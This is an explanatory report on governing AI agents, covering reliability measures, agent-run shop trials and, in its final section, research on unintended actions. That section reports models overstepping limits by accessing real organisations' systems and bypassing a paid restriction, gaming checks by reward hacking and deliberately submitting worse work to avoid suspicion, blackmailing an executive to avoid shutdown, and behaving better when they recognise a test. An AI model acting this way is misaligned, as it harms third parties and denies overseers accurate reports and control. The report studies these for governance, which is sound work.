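# Governing AI agents: unpredictable behaviour, opacity, and oversight of many agents at once

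## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to govern one?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human direction. A chatbot can suggest three hotels but leaves the booking to the user, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can book one itself. Most of the agents that businesses now use run on large language models, the same kind of program that powers chatbots. These agents write software, carry out research, process documents and answer customers' questions.

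Governing agents means deciding what they may do and who is accountable for the results, and monitoring what they do. It includes technical limits (permissions, spending caps, points at which the agent must stop and ask), the practices of the organisations that run agents, shared standards, and law.

### The loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a system that works in a loop. It plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and starts again. They do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that people would call planning if a person had produced it, and they imply nothing about understanding or intent.

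Inside the loop, the language model plans, but on its own it can only turn text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Tools are what the harness can operate for the model, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon for under £600, leaving on Friday after work. The harness passes the request to the model, along with a description of the tools. The model writes a request for a flight search, and the harness runs the search and returns a list of fares. The cheapest flight leaves at three in the afternoon, when the traveller's calendar shows a meeting, so the model picks a later one at £310. A hotel search finds a room at £130 a night, which brings the total for the flight and two nights to £570. Then the airline's checkout page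 adds £45 for a bag, which puts the trip £15 over budget.

The traveller never said what to do about bags. The agent might find a room at £115 a night, drop the bag, pay the extra £15, or stop and ask. Its autonomy is how much it decides without asking, and the harness can restrict that autonomy by holding every payment until a person approves it.

### How the model learns

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This repeats until the predictions are good. The developers don't write the resulting behaviour down as rules, which is one reason it can surprise them.

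Reinforcement learning adds practice at tasks. The model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Reid and colleagues credit much of the recent growth in agents' abilities to a version with "verifiable rewards", where a program can check the result, for example by running tests on the model's code.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it acts or answers. In the Lisbon example, it might contain the sum showing that the bag puts the total over budget. People can read this text, but it may not give the real reasons for an action.

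### Degrees of agency

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, acknowledges that researchers have never agreed on a definition of "AI agent". Defining an agent as a system that observes and acts in a loop would also include chess engines and self-driving cars. Much of the literature therefore treats agency as a matter of degree.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

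- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. The traveller named a budget and a destination, and left the airline and hotel open.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between. Paying for a room is more direct than recommending one.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its design or training aimed at a particular quantifiable objective.
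- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time. Money spent on the flight is no longer there for the hotel.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic. This is more convenient because the system makes the choices, but for the same reason the user has no say in which papers count as relevant.

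Some scholars object that calling software an "agent" hides the people behind it. They argue that designers control what their systems do, and that talk of machine agency gives designers an excuse. Chan and colleagues share the worry about excuses but defend attributing agency to these systems. They argue that systems that learn from data do things their developers did not foresee, and that denying this makes it harder to notice when people are giving up control. They also separate agency from responsibility. An employer can be liable for what an employee does, and attributing agency to a system moves no moral responsibility away from humans. Their position seems better because it lets one describe a system's behaviour accurately without first deciding who should be liable for it.

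Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and arrived at four dimensions, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so that modest powers over physical objects can rank as high as much greater powers inside a simulation. Goal complexity rises as a system breaks goals into subgoals and balances them against each other, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They scored four systems:

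| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The language models in the table are now old, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy scores as rough guides, but separating autonomy from efficacy is still useful. Chan and colleagues largely treat autonomy as part of directness of impact. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, AlphaGo can score as high on autonomy as Claude yet pose little danger, because it can change only the position on a board.

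Each dimension also affects a different governance choice. An agent with little autonomy may need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. An agent with greater efficacy can do more harm, so its safeguards should be stricter. If an agent's goal is simple, evaluators can use a simple test, such as comparing its summaries with ones written by people, but if the goal is complex, they may struggle to tell whether the agent did well. Generality affects whether rules for a single sector are enough.

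A profile describes the whole system and can change quickly. The same model scores differently once someone gives it a browser, a memory or a bank account. This complicates schemes that sort systems by risk, such as the EU AI Act, if they classify a system before it is given its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue against pursuing full autonomy unless developers can tightly contain what the system can affect, limit its capabilities and align it robustly with human aims.

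### The parties, and agents that direct other agents

The developer trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer uses the agent in its own operations or offers it to others, and the user gives it a particular task. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the roles in a similar way. In the Lisbon case, the developer might be an AI company and the deployer a travel website. One company can be both developer and deployer.

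The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. This is often the user, but when an employee has an agent book a work trip, the principal is the employer. The term comes from economics, where principal-agent theory studies what happens when someone delegates a task to another party with different information and incentives. Affected third parties have no part in the arrangement but still feel its effects. An example is a small hotel that receives forty automated bookings and then thirty-nine cancellations.

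Agents can also delegate. An orchestrating agent splits a task into pieces and starts sub-agents to work on them, often in parallel. The sub-agents may all be copies of one design, but each runs separately with its own instructions and information. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents. The exception was coding, where commercial products already started sub-agents for parts of a job. Reid and colleagues recommend that sub-agents generally receive only a subset of the orchestrating agent's permissions. For example, a sub-agent that only compares hotel prices does not need access to the payment card.

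Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their actions affect one another, even if different organisations run them. The connection can be as slight as a calendar that two agents both edit.

### How much agents can do alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need much less time.

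*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. In November 2026, METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

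The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

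A week's worth of software tasks is also different from a week in someone's job. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the gap, because it works best where a program can check the answer. This makes oversight harder, because agents tend to be weakest on the work where mistakes are also hardest to spot.

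### Why acting makes governance harder

Agents are unpredictable because the language models they run on can react to small changes in the wording of a request, lose track of long tasks and make things up. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the reader has a chance to catch it before acting on it. An agent may already have paid for the wrong flight and based its next steps on that booking. If each step of a 100-step task had an independent 99% chance of going right, the whole task would succeed only about 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this because they correct some of their errors, but the calculation shows why a level of reliability that is good enough for answering questions can be too low for taking actions.

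They are also opaque, meaning that people have trouble finding out why an agent did what it did. The reasons matter less when a model gives an answer, because a reader can often check the answer itself. A sum, for example, is right or wrong however the model reached it. The reasons matter more when an agent acts. It may have chosen the £115 room because it was the best value, or because the hotel's web page contained hidden text instructing agents to choose it. The booking looks the same in both cases, but only the second is a reason to stop using the agent.

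Overseeing many agents is hard because human attention does not grow with their number. The person who asks a chatbot a question normally reads the answer, but nobody reviews an agent's actions unless someone arranges it. If ten agents each take 200 actions an hour, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to check an action, every hour of activity takes more than five and a half hours to review. Agents started from the same specification also share its flaws, so their errors are less independent than those of ten employees might be, and the same mistake can appear in all of them before anyone has checked the first.

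## How consistently do AI agents behave?

An AI agent can complete a task once and fail when given the same task again. Agents have become much more capable since 2024, but researchers who have them repeat each task find that their reliability has improved more slowly.

### Why the same agent acts differently

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks less likely fragments. In the Lisbon example, the model might give one hotel a 55% chance and another 45%, so two runs could easily end in different bookings.

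At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment, but the output can still vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two fragments are almost equally likely, the small difference can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

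The wording of a request also affects what an agent does. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing to a person, but an agent may get only one of them right. The agent's surroundings also change, for example when fares go up, a search tool times out, or a database returns its columns in a new order.

Developers update models, and deployers rewrite instructions and replace tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends documenting every such change and retesting whatever it affects, because test results from the old configuration may no longer hold.

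Differences also carry over from step to step. If an agent misreads the calendar and books a Saturday flight, it will then look for a hotel from Saturday.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, then:

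- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100%. The chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

Pass@k suits work where it's easy to check which attempts succeeded. For example, a programmer can have an agent write eight versions of a function, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. Pass^k is more appropriate when every attempt counts, as when eight customers ask for refunds and the agent has to handle each request correctly.

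### How mistakes compound

By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

Agents can do better than these figures by running tests on their code, reading back a booking confirmation, or retrying a failed search. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before moving on, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it catches and repairs only half, its chance is 61%.

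However, checking can't undo some actions, such as a non-refundable payment, and an agent may miss its own mistake for the same reason it made it. The steps also aren't independent, because a wrong date in one step makes later errors more likely. The 37% figure therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

### Measuring reliability

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use if its stated confidence helps users predict when it will fail. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. Separating successes from failures is a different ability, called discrimination.

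Rabanser and colleagues include both in a set of twelve metrics, which they group under four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve web browsing, files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

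Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and had a language model judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
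|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs match in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost | Outcomes varied for all models; runs shared the same kinds of action more than the same order |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with failures and formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
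| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm results | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The metric for consistent outcomes is strict. Each task's score is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both are perfectly consistent. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04.

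Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

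The size of this gap depends on some debatable choices. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally and leaves out safety. The team also tried only one harness per benchmark, and the 26 airline tasks are a small sample. But outcomes were inconsistent on both benchmarks, and that finding doesn't depend on the weights.

### Do newer models change the picture?

The newest models in that study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, so enough capability must eventually bring consistency. It is unclear how close the latest models are to that point.

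Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and got at least one right answer in every family. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. The best model reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

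That drop is roughly what chance would produce. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right about 89% of the time. So the best models' mistakes seem to be scattered across many questions they can usually answer, which makes the mistakes hard to anticipate.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because it includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. It also poses single questions, with no tools or long tasks. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a concern mainly for agents that work from images or by looking at a screen.

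Evidence on longer tasks is mixed. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, five times. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of $7,524 and a reported spread of ±$1,346, or 18% of the average. GPT-6 Astra made about twice as much, $15,515, and its spread was only 7%. But Claude Opus 5 earned only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7, and its spread was wider, at 19% against 11%. Five runs give only a rough idea of spread, so these figures don't establish a trend. Newer models fail less often, but none of this evidence suggests deployers can stop testing for consistency.

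### A shop run by an agent

In the best-known field trial, held in 2025 with Andon Labs, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a workplace messaging service. When the shelves needed restocking, it emailed Andon Labs, whose employees came in to do it.

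Claudius did some of this well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk an employee had asked for, and refused orders for sensitive items. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes at a loss. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

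From 31 March to 1 April, the agent claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money, and Anthropic never established what had triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer Claude models, better tools and revised instructions. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic also added an agent to act as CEO, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The CEO ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

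Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. Claudius also remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a test by Wall Street Journal reporters in their own newsroom, in which the system gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at over $1,000, though the newspaper's headline put it in the hundreds.

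By June 2026, the AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office was running so smoothly that Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, found it "a bit boring" and doubted that humans could do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that when about 25 journalists gave a similar agent dozens of orders at once, it lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

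Andon Labs has since moved on to harder businesses. Its agent Mona runs a café in Stockholm, and Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. In a test that began on 30 November 2026, three of the newest models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, but sold nothing.

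Results also varied within a single model. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Those totals match five businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose losses ranged from $95 for a business with no sales to $503 for one that printed funeral programmes. Some of this variation is luck, since the agents chose different businesses and 77 hours is a short time to find customers. But a company that tried the model once would have learned little about how it would perform the next time.

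### People are inconsistent too

A deployer might reply that employees also forget things, make mistakes and have bad days. Anthropic made a similar point after the first trial, saying that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

There is evidence that people are inconsistent too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent. *CogGym* (2026) compares people's answers with repeated runs of AI models on the same questions, and the models' answers varied markedly less. However, it compares many different people with repeated runs of the same model, so it doesn't show that a model is more consistent than an individual person.

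Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna was also at fault, because it had forgotten the policy it had written.

Perfect consistency is the wrong standard, but human inconsistency is easier to manage than an agent's. Any manager can see that a worker is late for most shifts and plan around it. Few managers would think to check whether an agent that writes good software can also count mugs. An update can also change an agent overnight, whereas an employee stays the same person from one month to the next.

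Agents built on the same model share flaws in a way that ten employees don't, which is why Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying their separate failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail. If two agents each miss 10% of errors, the pair would miss 1% if they failed independently, but could miss close to 10% if they tend to miss the same ones. These figures don't include errors that spread from one agent to another.

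A fair comparison would give people and agents the same job several times, with the checks each would have in practice, and include the cost of those checks.

### What an average score leaves out

Suppose an airline is choosing between two customer service agents that each handle 90% of requests correctly. One always fails on group bookings, which make up 10% of requests, and gets everything else right. The other fails on a random tenth of all requests. With 1,000 requests a day, each makes about 100 mistakes. The airline can deploy the first agent safely by sending group bookings to a person. With the second, it must either check all 1,000 requests or accept the mistakes, unless the agent's confidence is reliably lower on the requests it gets wrong.

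Both agents have the same average score, which is the number most benchmarks report. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own.

An average also counts a badly formatted reply and a refund to the wrong customer as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. A deployer also cannot tell from the average how much the cost of a task varies between runs, or whether some successes came from reward hacking.

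A deployer can partly measure how consistently an agent behaves by running the exact system it plans to use many times on the kinds of request it handles. But ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. If an agent completes 100 representative test runs without failing, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. At 1,000 requests a day, that could still mean almost 30 failures a day.

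## Why do agents take actions nobody asked for?

Some unwanted actions are plain mistakes, such as the Lisbon agent misreading a date and booking the wrong Friday. In other cases, the agent competently pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, it might get the trip under £600 by claiming a student discount for a traveller who isn't a student.

More capable models generally make fewer mistakes, but they may also find more unintended strategies, because those strategies help them succeed on the measure they are given. Retrying helps with mistakes but can make unintended strategies a bigger problem. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem honestly in 2% of attempts and fools the automatic check in another 2%. Software that retries until the check passes will almost always get a pass, but half of those passes will be fake.

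### Limits that nobody stated

The traveller never thought to forbid false discounts. Every instruction leaves out limits like this one, and an agent has to infer them from its training and surroundings.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and it was not told which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

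Clearer limits would probably have helped there, but they might have helped less with Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic edited the model's evidence to make this claim harder to maintain, the model wrote more often that harm was possible but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

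Milder cases occur in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction on data that was available only with a token or for a fee. The harm was minimal, but a fee is a kind of stated limit, and the agent treated it as a technical obstacle.

### Reward hacking

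Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a developer might reward a programming agent based only on whether its code passes a set of tests. The agent can pass by fixing the code or by weakening the tests. Both earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning makes both more likely. If weakening the tests is easier, the agent succeeds that way more often, so training strengthens that behaviour more.

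*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from recent models. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

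Developers can close a loophole once they know about it. The second example is more worrying because the model's output took account of the people who might look for one.

### How training spreads habits nobody rewarded

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit that the reward never measures, if the habit tends to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, where training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is:

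change in a trait's frequency = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait receive more reward on average than attempts without it. Suppose that in one attempt out of five, a model works out how the grader will mark its answer. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 50%, for an average of 56%. Nobody rewards the habit directly, but after one round of training it appears in 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.56, or about 29%, of attempts, and after a second round it appears in 39%.

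Real training moves in smaller steps and can create behaviours that were absent at the start. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they observed.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and elsewhere, has a similar aim. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that fool only one set of tests. So adding variety, a standard remedy for narrow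 learning, could also encourage models to seek reward.

### Training a model to please its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that affects what the model does. Reward-seeking is broader than reward hacking, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Developers who watch it during training therefore can't tell it apart from a model that does what they intend.

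To separate the two, the team gave two copies of a model opposite information by training each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed this. Both copies then did coding tasks that mentioned neither preference. If the first copy used double quotes much more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

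The documents had to describe two authorities who wanted different things, because in an earlier version with only one authority, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The team also tested the method on models it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

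They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short programming problems and weaker on some longer tasks.

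A further experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For the early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late-stage model had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it break its promise less often when they said the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty might not last if the model concluded that nobody was grading it.

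Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 percentage points to 86. In another, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

These results don't show that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not replicate the o3 effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 had less reinforcement learning, or a different kind. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

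### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Direct instructions not to cause such harm reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

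Critics called the scenario contrived. Even Apolo, an AI vendor that defended the research, concedes that engineers don't usually copy their company's AI into emails about their affairs. But it argues that a tendency towards "survival at all costs" would be a symptom of something wrong in the training, however artificial the test that revealed it.

The critics are right that 96% is a poor estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail someone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as a fictional AI would. In a related scenario, misbehaviour was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude.

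But artificial tests can also make models look better than they are. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. A model's statements are weak evidence of its beliefs, but the size of the difference suggests that some models behave better when they recognise a test. A model can still do harm while calling a situation fictional, as Mythos 5 did in the security incidents when it attacked real systems and called the internet a simulation.

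Newer models do much better on the original test. According to Anthropic's shorter post on the research, also called *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. Some of the improvement on such tests may come from models recognising that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested. The problem also extends beyond one scenario. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

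### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came largely from a gap in this training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, and what the model learned from them didn't carry over to acting as an agent.

Researchers tried several additions to the training of Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a fragment of text.

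| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is surprising because the test put the AI in a dilemma, while in the training advice a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on this advice also produced the best overall results on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test is riskier because it can improve the test score without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often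 than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encourage it.

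What a model learns from good examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values.

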